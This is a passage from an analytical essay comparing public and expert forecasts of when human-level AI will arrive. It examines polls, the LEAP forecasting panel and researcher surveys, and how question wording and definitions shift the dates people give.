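The 2025 result is the most surprising, because its definition is demanding. According to the polling firm Bryson Gillette's own account, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that expert-level AI would carry out original research from start to finish without human guidance, treat patients as well as specialist doctors do, and run a company's strategy over several years. Half of the public apparently expected all this by the autumn of 2027.

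The same description listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as actively working to develop such systems, which gave respondents some reason to expect them soon. Within five years, 49% expected superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best people at virtually all mental work. The institute describes this as a majority, which it narrowly isn't, although with a margin of error of 2.2 points the true share could be above half.

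### Respondents who say it already exists

In Public First's poll, 28% of Americans said that someone had already developed an AI as smart as a human. Dupont and colleagues probably counted them in the 55% who named a date before 2040. If so, only about 27% predicted that it would arrive between 2024 and the end of the 2030s.

Respondents could interpret the phrase "as smart as a human" in different ways. Some might well apply it to a chatbot that writes better letters than most people, or to any computer that is good at arithmetic. Others set a standard that has little to do with work, and more than 40% thought that no AI could match a person's intelligence unless it could feel emotions. The same sample was more cautious on a more concrete question. When people rated the likelihood that an AI could do their own job as well as they did within 20 years, the average score was 4.7 out of 10.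 Most of them probably weren't thinking of a machine that could do nearly all human work by 2040.

The AIMS medians have a similar weakness. The Sentience Institute did not define artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI or superintelligence, because it wanted to record what the terms meant to ordinary people. The median respondent expected AGI in two years and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five, although specialists generally use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for much the same thing. The institute interprets this to mean that Americans expect AI to become general first and to reach human and superhuman ability soon afterwards. A simpler possibility is that many respondents did not know what "general" meant here and took AGI to be something close to existing AI.

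Anthis and colleagues counted "already happened" as zero years, which lowers the median estimate. They reported the effect for another milestone, sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. In the main AIMS survey of April and May 2023, 20% of 1,169 people said sentient AI already existed. The median was five years with those people included and ten years without them.

The Future of Life Institute's 49% may include such answers as well, since "already exists" was the first option on Bryson Gillette's list.

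Few of GovAI's respondents seem to have believed that HLMI already existed, so the survey's early dates need another explanation. Respondents were given a definition of HLMI but no option to say that it already existed. Anyone who believed it did should have put the chance of its existing in ten years above 95%. Only 157 people did, or 9% of those who answered, and some of them presumably just thought it was coming soon.

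### Respondents who say it will never exist

Counting "never" answers, by contrast, moves the median later, and a pollster can remove this effect by excluding them. Anthis and colleagues did this for all the AIMS medians. Of every 100 respondents asked about sentient AI in 2023, 20 said it already existed, 70 gave a number of years and 10 said never. With the answers ordered from earliest to latest, excluding the 10 who said never makes the median roughly the 45th answer, which was five years. Also excluding the 20 who said it already existed makes it about the 55th, which was ten years. With everyone included, the median would be about the 50th answer, somewhere between five and ten years.

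The wording also affected how many people said never. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 24% said no and 38% were not sure. But only 10% chose never on a separate question that asked them to guess the number of years and had no option to be unsure. Some of the respondents who contributed to the short medians probably did not already believe that sentient AI was coming.

In Sweden, "never" was the majority view. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. They asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans. Only those who said yes had to say when. Among the 938 who gave a usable answer, the results were:

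| Under 1 year | 1–5 years | 6–10 years | 11–15 years | 16–20 years | Over 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 4.1% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 71.6% |

About 13% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years. In GovAI's survey, the median American thought it as likely as not to arrive in that time.

The Swedish median also depends heavily on how "never" answers are treated. With them included, the median answer is that human-level AI will never arrive. If the researchers had dropped them, as Anthis and colleagues did, the median would have fallen early in the 11–15 year band, and they could have reported that Swedes expected human-level AI by about 2035. Fors Connolly and colleagues write in their summary that people projected AGI more than 20 years ahead, but among respondents who thought it would arrive, the most common answer was 6–10 years.

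Swedes may be more sceptical than Americans, but the questions also differed. The Swedish question was about machines that could do "all types of jobs", so a person who can't picture a robot as a midwife or a priest has to answer no. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that this wording encouraged scepticism, because AI researchers also give much later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks. Their survey also found that more Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than expected machines that could do every job (28%), which supports this suspicion. The yes-or-no format matters too, because someone who sees a 40% chance of human-level AI has to answer no, whereas GovAI's slider would have recorded the 40%.

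American polls have found far fewer people who rule it out. According to Bryson Gillette, very few respondents in 2025 thought that expert-level or superhuman AI would never exist, although they could choose that answer. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a poll for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 how likely AI was to "ultimately" become more intelligent than people. They found that 67% thought it at least moderately likely, including 40% who thought it at least highly likely, and 15% thought it not at all likely. The question set no date, so the answers don't show when respondents expected human-level AI, but they suggest that most Americans accept the date questions' premise that it will eventually arrive.

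### How firm these expectations are

Elsey and Moss warned that people may answer questions on such an unfamiliar subject with "pseudo-opinions", which they make up on the spot. The figures above give this some support. If people had settled views on sentient AI, their answers would not shift so much when the "not sure" option was removed, and few people with a clear idea of AGI would expect it three years before human-level AI. But random guessing would not produce early dates in one American poll after another. Respondents seem to share an impression that powerful AI is close, without much of a view about what it will be able to do or when exactly it will arrive.

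It is difficult to say whether that impression has strengthened. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review for GovAI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues found a lack of high-quality studies that track opinion over time, and stressed how much results depend on wording, sampling and timing. The two series that repeat a question about dates show different trends. In Public First's polls, the share of Americans who expected an AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, from 56% to 55%. In the AIMS survey, the expected date of sentient AI moved significantly closer between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT was released between those two AIMS surveys but before both Public First polls, which may explain why only the AIMS results changed much.

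Pollsters more often ask whether AI is developing too fast. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said it was (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The AIMS figure for 2023 was 49%, but 19% of that sample were not sure. Excluding them raises the figure to 60%, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. People who answer "too fast" do not necessarily expect human-level AI soon, because they can object to the pace of today's chatbots and data centres without expecting machines to take over most human work.

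## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which experts expect faster progress than the public

Comparing these polls with experts' forecasts requires a different survey, with a different definition of human-level AI. LEAP makes the comparison easier because its experts, superforecasters and members of the American public all answer the same questions. But few of those questions are about human-level AI itself, and the answers to them are hard to interpret.

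### How the panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute sends out a "wave" of five or six questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. Some people skip waves. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 of the 339 experts answered the second wave, in August and September 2025, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

Many questions concern a figure that people can look up later, such as the share of American ride-hailing trips provided by driverless cars. Respondents usually give three numbers as their forecast, their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A 25th percentile of 8% means that the respondent sees a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be 8% or lower. The 50th percentile is the respondent's middle estimate, and the median expert's forecast in LEAP's results is usually the median of all the experts' middle estimates. For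 other questions, respondents give the probability of an event.

Murphy and colleagues tried to encourage careful answers. They gave all three groups the same background information, including the latest known value of the figure where one existed. Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. Accurate forecasters can also win prizes, based on proper scoring rules under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. In the first three waves, the median time per survey was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for the public. Even the public's median was more than twice the time taken by the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers.

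The prizes probably improve short-range forecasts more than long-range ones. Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 until 2040, and a respondent who is paid $8 today may not think much about how the forecast will score then.

### The first three waves

These are some of the forecasts that Murphy and colleagues published in November 2025. The first four rows give medians and the last two give averages.

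| Forecast | Latest figure shown | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 19% | 75% | 50% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | – | 25% | 15% |
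| Chance that AI is at least a "technology of the century" by 2040 | – | 63% | 43% |
| Chance that AI is at least a "technology of the millennium" by 2040 | – | 32% | 22% |

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a PhD student several days. The last two rows use the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic. Credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity is a technology of the century (level 8), and the printing press and the Industrial Revolution are technologies of the millennium (level 9). Only events such as the rise of humans reach level 10.

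The public also expects considerable progress, though slower than the experts do. The median member of the public expected AI to assist with five times as many work hours in 2030 as the figure shown to respondents, and driverless cars to provide over 40 times as large a share of rides. A score of 50% on FrontierMath is also high by human standards. In a contest at MIT, eight teams of exceptional undergraduates and specialists had four and a half hours to solve 23 of the problems, and the teams together solved 35% of them.

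The experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Murphy and colleagues did not ask the panel about that claim, but nothing in the median expert's forecasts for 2030 suggests agreement with it.

One of the published comparisons overstates the gap. According to the paper's footnotes, the experts' median forecasts for the share of papers that will engage with AI by 2030 were 32% in physics and 37% in both materials science and medicine, while the public's were 27%, 30% and 30%. The public's medians are therefore about four-fifths of the experts', but the main text puts the ratio at about two-thirds.

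### How far apart the groups are

To summarize all the questions at once, Murphy and colleagues used a statistic called Cliff's delta. It compares every expert with every member of the public. If the $n$ experts give forecasts $x_i$ and the $m$ members of the public give forecasts $y_j$, then

$$\delta = \frac{\#(x_i > y_j) - \#(x_i < y_j)}{nm}$$

where $\#$ stands for the number of pairs. Suppose that three experts forecast 10%, 18% and 30% for some measure of progress, and three members of the public forecast 5%, 10% and 20%. The expert's number is higher in six of the nine pairs and lower in two, with one tie, so $\delta$ is $(6-2)/9$, or 0.44. A value of 1 would mean that every expert forecast more progress than every member of the public, and a value of 0 that neither group tended to be ahead.

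Across LEAP's forecasts, $\delta$ was 0.16. Ties aside, this means a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. For work hours, $\delta$ was 0.29, which raises that figure to roughly 65%. The two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal, so knowing that someone is an AI expert is only a weak guide to that person's forecast.

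The difference between the experts and the public is more consistent in direction than in size. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts from 14 questions, counting each year and each percentile separately. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts and significantly more in 21%, with no significant difference in the other 9%. However, the 68 comparisons are far from independent, because many come from the same question. The question about AI-discovered drugs accounts for nine of them, and the public expected more progress in four of those nine.

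At least on the questions about drugs and driverless cars, the public expected slower growth than the experts did. For 2027, the median member of the public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of sales, against 1.6% for the median expert. The two medians did not differ significantly for 2030, but the experts' median was much higher for 2040. On driverless cars, the experts already gave higher estimates for 2027, and $\delta$ rose from 0.16 for that year to 0.26 for 2030.

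The groups also differed most over how far AI might go if progress was fast. For driverless cars in 2030, the median 25th percentile was 8% among experts and 5% among the public, while the median 75th percentile was 35% among experts and 20% among the public. Comparing only the middle estimates therefore misses part of the disagreement.

One might suspect that employees of AI companies, who have an interest in the technology, pulled the experts' forecasts up. Murphy and colleagues found little sign of this. They compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers with one another in 408 tests, and 32 of these gave a significant difference. About 20 would do so by chance. (The groups are small, so the tests could have missed modest differences.)

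Superforecasters agreed with the experts more often than not, and usually expected less progress where they disagreed. Their forecasts did not always fall between those of the experts and the public. Their median for driverless cars in 2030 was 8%, below the public's 12%, and their median for AI-discovered drugs in 2040 was 45%, far above the experts' 25%.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

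On one broad question in the first wave, the public seemed to expect faster progress than the experts. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average member of the public gave this scenario a 26% chance and the average expert 23%. The rapid scenario is closer to human-level AI than anything else in the first three waves, so this exception could matter more than many of the results in which experts expected faster progress.

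But the question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress they had seen, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the paper had reported a forecast share of panelists as a probability. A pseudonymous writer on the same forum, titotal, then explained in detail why the two differ.

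Suppose a respondent thinks progress will be rapid with probability $p$. If it is, the respondent expects a share $a$ of panelists to say so. If it isn't, a share $b$ will call it rapid anyway. The expected share of panelists who choose "rapid" is then

$$s = pa + (1-p)b$$

With figures that titotal uses, 23% for $p$, 90% for $a$ and 20% for $b$, the answer is 36%. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the respondent look far more bullish than the 23% warrants. The share equals the probability for every value of $p$ only if the respondent trusts the panel completely, so that $a$ is 100% and $b$ is zero.

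The best answer also depends on the scoring. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, as titotal reports it does here, a respondent should give the average of the possible outcomes, 36%. If the penalty grew in direct proportion to the error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. Someone who misread the question would write 23%.

Many people probably misread the question. With its three scenarios, it runs to three and a half pages, and it doesn't end with a reminder of what respondents have to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted making the mistake. The researchers made it too, in a footnote to their paper that described the question as asking for a probability.

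The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who helps to lead the project, defended the form of the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panelists' votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward the accurate ones. Karger also pointed out that the paper's main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this point, but suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a question about the panel for scoring.

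The public's three-point lead could easily come from less trust in the panel. Suppose both groups saw a 5% chance of rapid progress and expected 90% of panelists to recognize it. The experts' answer of 23% would then follow if they thought 19% of panelists would wrongly call slower progress rapid, and the public's 26% would follow if the public thought 23% would. The answers therefore don't show whether the public expected faster or slower progress than the experts.

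Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a good deal of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less than that had no lower option. This makes answers to the scenario question harder to interpret, but it applies to both groups and doesn't obviously favour either.

titotal found the same "percentage of the panel" phrasing in two other LEAP questions. One asks how many panelists will agree that each item on a list is a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. The other is probably a question about barriers to the adoption of AI. All of these went into the 68 tests, so the summary figures for experts and the public are slightly less solid than they look. The six forecasts in the table above are not affected. Four of them concern measurable quantities, and the two about the Technological Richter Scale come from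 a question that did ask for probabilities.

### The same scenarios, with probabilities

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Each respondent estimated the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy both overall and under each scenario.

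The panel's scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, and a capability counts only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced human a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of the jobs that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerical worker, and robots can help in any home or factory.

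The median respondent in all five groups, including the public, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, a small fall in the share of people in the labour force, and annual economic growth of 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict growth of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists on average gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61.4% chance. According to Karger and colleagues, differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

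Economic growth is an insensitive measure of what people expect from AI, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict LEAP. The economists forecast growth of only 3.5% even if AI progress is rapid. Someone who expected about 2.4% otherwise, and who became 10 percentage points more confident in the rapid scenario, would raise their growth forecast by about a tenth of a percentage point. Two groups could therefore hold quite different views of AI and still both forecast 2.5%. Still, the study makes it harder to believe that the public generally disagrees with experts about the next few years.

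Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement among experts about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon such AI would exist. Groups with similar forecasts still favoured different policies. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers but only 13.7% supported a job guarantee, whereas the public favoured both.

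### What changed by the spring of 2026

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. A model has an 80% time horizon of three hours if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert three hours. When the wave began, the record 80% time horizon was an hour and a half.

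| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The groups nearly agreed about the next eight months, but their forecasts for what came next differed by up to nine years, a gap too large to be explained by their short-range differences. The time horizon has to double about one and a half times to get from 3 hours to 8, and the public forecast one doubling in eight months. At that pace, the record would have reached 8 hours by about the end of 2027. All three groups therefore expected progress to slow, and the public expected it almost to stop.

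This may make the public's view sound more deliberate than it was. The medians for the two questions can belong to different people, and plenty of respondents may have answered the second without working out what the first implied. Still, the pattern is similar to the one for AI-discovered drugs, where the public was level with the experts or ahead of them at first and fell behind later. (Three days before the wave closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the public and superforecasters had underestimated recent progress most.)

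The institute also repeated the question about the Technological Richter Scale, nine months after first asking it. For each person who answered both times, it multiplied every level by the probability the person gave it and added up the results. The averages were:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
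| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to everyone moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for instance from "technology of the century" to "technology of the millennium". The public's rise is equivalent to moving 7 points. As a result, the gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 of a level to 0.81, while superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts.

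The experts did not change their minds dramatically, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both waves, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much. The clearest movement was towards the middle of the scale, with the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rising from 38% to 53%.

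The public was also less likely than experts to expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive (42% versus 57.5%). This raises the possibility that people gave low forecasts to express disapproval.

Results from the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, count against that explanation. Respondents estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. People who wanted to register their dislike of AI would have had good reason to choose a high number. It seems more likely that the public expected AI to have smaller effects in general, including harmful ones.

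Part of the difference between experts and the public may be about what capable AI will achieve rather than how soon it will exist. In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, respondents forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, first assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and then rapid progress. The median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths in the first case and 500,000 in the second. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the public and the superforecasters also expected fewer deaths under rapid progress, but with a smaller difference between the two cases. These diseases are an unusual case, since many respondents blamed the deaths on poverty and weak health systems, which better AI may do little to change. Still, the result illustrates that people who forecast a small impact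 from AI do not necessarily expect it to arrive late.

### The missing date for the public

In the eighth wave LEAP also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This is a demanding standard for office work, but it leaves out plumbing, nursing and everything else that needs a body, which Walsh's "most human professions" and GovAI's "almost all" economically relevant tasks did not. (A footnote in the institute's own announcement gives a stricter version, in which AI beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The longer definition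 appears with the results.)

Unlike in the question about slow and rapid progress, respondents here gave a probability: that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. They then gave the year in which this would happen if it happened at all. Because these forecasts concern the panel's agreement rather than AGI's arrival, a respondent who expects the panelists to be slow to agree should give a later date than the one on which they expect AGI to appear.

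The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a majority would form before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047. Both median years assume that a majority forms this century, so the years by which the overall chance reaches 50% would be somewhat later.

LEAP's published findings show that the public expects slower progress in specific abilities and a smaller effect on society than the experts do. They do not show that the public also expects human-level AI to arrive later, because the institute's announcement does not report when the public expects AGI.

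A reader can't infer that from the other answers either. A system that met LEAP's definition of AGI would almost certainly be able to do eight-hour programming tasks, so the public, which expects those in 2037, ought to expect AGI in 2037 or later. That could still be before 2050, when the experts expect it. The median expert put two decades between the programming tasks and AGI, but the public may expect a much shorter gap between an AI that can do a day's programming and one that can do any office job. If it expects a gap of less than 13 years, it expects AGI before the experts do, even though it expects the programming tasks seven years later.

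## Whether the gap remains when both groups are given the same definition

In 2017, Walsh gave AI experts and lay readers the same definition, and the readers' date was 22 years earlier than the experts'. A difference in definition therefore can't explain that gap. It might explain some of the larger gap that Zhang and Dafoe reported for GovAI, because the two forecasts they compared were about different machines. The Forecasting Research Institute also gave experts and the public one definition of AGI, but its announcement doesn't include the public's date.

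Grace and colleagues asked researchers about machines that beat human workers at every task and cost less, while GovAI asked the public about machines that beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Most Americans speak only English, so a machine could interpret in court better than most of them could and still be worse than a professional interpreter, or cost more. It would then meet the public's definition for this task but not the researchers'.

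An easier target should be reached sooner, so some of the 35 years between the public's forecast of 2026 and the researchers' forecast of 2061 may come from the definitions rather than from disagreement about AI. Zhang and Dafoe considered this objection in the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on the forecasts. They thought the gap was too large for the definitions to explain, and said a pilot survey using the definition from the 2016 expert survey had produced similar results.

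### The pilot survey of July 2017

Zhang and Dafoe ran the pilot on 13 and 14 July 2017, eleven months before the main survey, on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. The median respondent gave a 44% chance of human-level AI by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. These results would seriously weaken the objection if the respondents had answered the same question as the experts.

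But the definition printed alongside these results differs from the experts' definition. It describes computer systems that "can operate with the intelligence of an average human being" and that complete tasks or make decisions as successfully as the average human can. It doesn't require machines to match more than an average person or to do every task, and it doesn't mention cost. The table lists it with the other definitions, including one from a 2019 survey of researchers.

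| Survey | Respondents | Work the machines must do | Standard they must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers |
| July 2017 pilot | Americans on Mechanical Turk | Tasks and decisions, with no share given | As good as the average human |
| June 2018 | American public | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Better than the median human |
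| 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do the task |

The mistake is hard to explain, since Zhang and Dafoe both co-wrote the paper on the 2016 survey. The chapter may reproduce the wrong text, but it presents that text as the definition respondents saw. If they did see it, the pilot gives no direct evidence of how the public would answer if given the experts' stricter definition.

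The pilot shows that the early dates of 2018 were not peculiar to one wording or sample. It is also weak evidence that lay people pay little attention to the definition. The pilot's definition was, if anything, easier to meet than the 2018 one, so its respondents should have given higher probabilities, but theirs were lower by 10 points at ten years, 8 at twenty and 5 at fifty. (The ten-year difference falls to 6 points without the people who gave no answer in 2018, whom GovAI had counted as 54%.) Respondents may have skimmed both definitions and answered from a general idea of machines as clever as people. If so, the experts' definition might not have changed their answers much, and Zhang and Dafoe could be right even though the pilot doesn't prove it.

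That inference is weak, because the two surveys reached different people. The chapter doesn't give the number of respondents in the pilot or the spread of their answers. If Mechanical Turk workers were more sceptical than other Americans, that could have hidden a real effect of the easier definition.

Lay people also pay some attention to wording. In the 2024 Swedish survey, whose question covered all types of jobs, 72% of respondents said machines would never reach that level. That question is closer to the experts' definition than anything GovAI asked the public, although the two surveys also differed in other ways.

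### How far a change of wording can move experts

Zhang and Dafoe also replied that a difference in definition could not produce a gap as large as 35 years, but researchers' own answers suggest that it could. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation.

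| What machines can do better and more cheaply | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates are 69 years apart, almost twice the gap between the public surveyed by GovAI and the experts. In the 2022 edition they were 104 years apart, at 2060 and 2164. A difference in wording can therefore change experts' forecasts by many decades.

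Automating every occupation is not obviously harder than automating every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is difficult to think of an occupation they could not do. Respondents who take the questions literally should therefore give about the same date for occupations as for tasks, or an earlier one.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ, but they point to what came before each question. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for that too. Someone who has just predicted that one job won't be automated until the next century can hardly expect all jobs to be automatable by 2047. The question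 about tasks had no such lead-in. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that seems unlikely to account for a difference of 69 years.

Respondents asked about "every task" may be thinking of work in general, not of the last task to be automated. Another result from the 2023 survey fits this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. The median answer implied that, at the same pace, the area would reach that level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years forecast for every task than to the 93 forecast for every occupation, so the answers about "every task" look more like forecasts of when a researcher's own area will reach human level than forecasts of when all human jobs will end.

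Sarma and colleagues list such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Because of these effects, Zhang and Dafoe can't rule out, from the size of the gap alone, that different definitions contributed to it in GovAI's comparison. But we can infer little from the contrast between tasks and occupations about the difference at issue here, between "almost all" and "every".

That difference does appear in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which covers a survey of people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The 164 people who gave complete responses estimated when AI systems could together do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human. The median respondent expected an even chance of reaching these levels in 10, 25 and 50 years, so the wait doubled between 90% and 99%. Fifteen people gave answers of more than 5,000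 years for the 99% level, which the researchers counted as "never", compared with six for the 90% level.

The 90% level is fairly close to the definition GovAI had given the public a month or two earlier. Both concern almost all paid work and use an ordinary person as the standard. The conference attendees' median date was 2043 and the public's aggregate date was 2026, so the gap under similar definitions was 17 years, about half the original 35.

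The figure of 17 years may be too low. Of the 164 responses, 45 came from a conference devoted to human-level AI, whose attendees expected every level to arrive sooner than other respondents did. All respondents also answered fixed-probability questions, which tend to produce earlier dates than the fixed-year questions GovAI used.

The doubling from 90% to 99% may also exaggerate how much a stricter definition changes forecasts in an ordinary survey. These respondents saw the levels in ascending order on successive pages, so they probably felt they were expected to give a later date for 99% of tasks than for 90%. Someone who sees only one definition wouldn't feel that pressure.

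### Researchers who answered almost the same question as the public

The closest match to GovAI's question comes from a 2019 survey in which each researcher saw only one definition. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) contacted all 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML in 2018 and received 524 responses, 289 of which contained a usable forecast of human-level AI. Zhang and Dafoe were both on the team, and the definition is clearly based on the one they had given the public.

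HLMI here meant that machines could collectively do almost all (more than 90%) of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do each task in 2019. As in the public's version, respondents had to ignore work that law or custom reserves for people. The researchers also had a specific list of tasks in O\*NET, an American database of the work done in current occupations.

In aggregate, they gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. The public's date was 2026, so the gap was 34 years, where the comparison with the 2016 experts had given 35. The chances for particular years show the same disagreement:

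| | Public, asked in 2018 | Researchers, asked in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 years ahead | 54% by 2028 | 5% by 2030 |
| About 20 years ahead | 70% by 2038 | 18% by 2040 |
| About 50 years ahead | 88% by 2068 | 63% by 2070 |

The public's figures are GovAI's published medians. The researchers' figures come from a single curve, which Zhang and colleagues did not build in the same way as the 2016 aggregate. They again fitted a Gamma curve to each person's answers, with a shape $k_j$ and a scale $\theta_j$. But instead of averaging the curves, they took the median shape and the median scale and drew one curve from those two numbers:

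$$\tilde F(t) = F\left(t;\ \operatorname{median}(k_j),\ \operatorname{median}(\theta_j)\right)$$

This method gives less weight to unusual respondents and produces a steeper curve, with lower probabilities in the early years. For the researchers' 2016 answers, averaging the curves gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, while using the medians gives only 2%. The 5% in the table would therefore probably be higher under the older method, though still far below the public's 54%. The 50% date in the 2019 data is close to 2060 under either method.

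A more serious difficulty is that the two surveys of researchers were three years apart. If, between 2016 and 2019, experts had come to expect human-level AI later, the easier definition could have cancelled out that shift and left their date unchanged. Zhang and colleagues could partly check this, because they also recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016. They matched 49 of them to their earlier answers and gave them the original, stricter definition. This group's aggregate date moved from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019.

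Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the full 2016 sample with their new method and got a forecast of 2058. If the whole field's forecast had moved 14 years later, as it did for the group of 49, researchers who saw the strict definition in 2019 would have said 2072. Those who saw the easier one said 2060, so the definition would have accounted for 12 years, or about a third of GovAI's gap.

That estimate is very rough. With so few people, the change from 2062 to 2076 was not statistically significant, so the definition's true effect could be zero or well over 12 years. The group was also not quite typical. Researchers with first degrees from Asia, who tend to give early dates, made up 14% of the 2016 respondents who answered again and 29% of those who did not.

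The two definitions also still differ over whom the machines must beat. The public in GovAI's survey compared them with the median human at each task, while the researchers compared them with the median human paid to do it. The median human has never filled a tooth, so on a literal reading a machine could meet the public's definition in dentistry by being slightly better than someone with no training, whereas the researchers' definition required it to beat a working dentist. Few members of the public are likely to have read the definition this way, since people naturally picture a machine doing dentistry properly. But those who did were predicting an easier milestone than the researchers were, and no survey has measured how much that matters.

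Other surveys also suggest that experts' dates depend only weakly on how strict the definition is. Walsh's AI experts and the researchers surveyed in 2016 both gave 2061 despite different definitions, and the date from the 2019 survey is only a year earlier. The samples and calculation methods differ, but experts seem to have had a general idea of human-level AI in mind, as respondents to GovAI's pilot may have.

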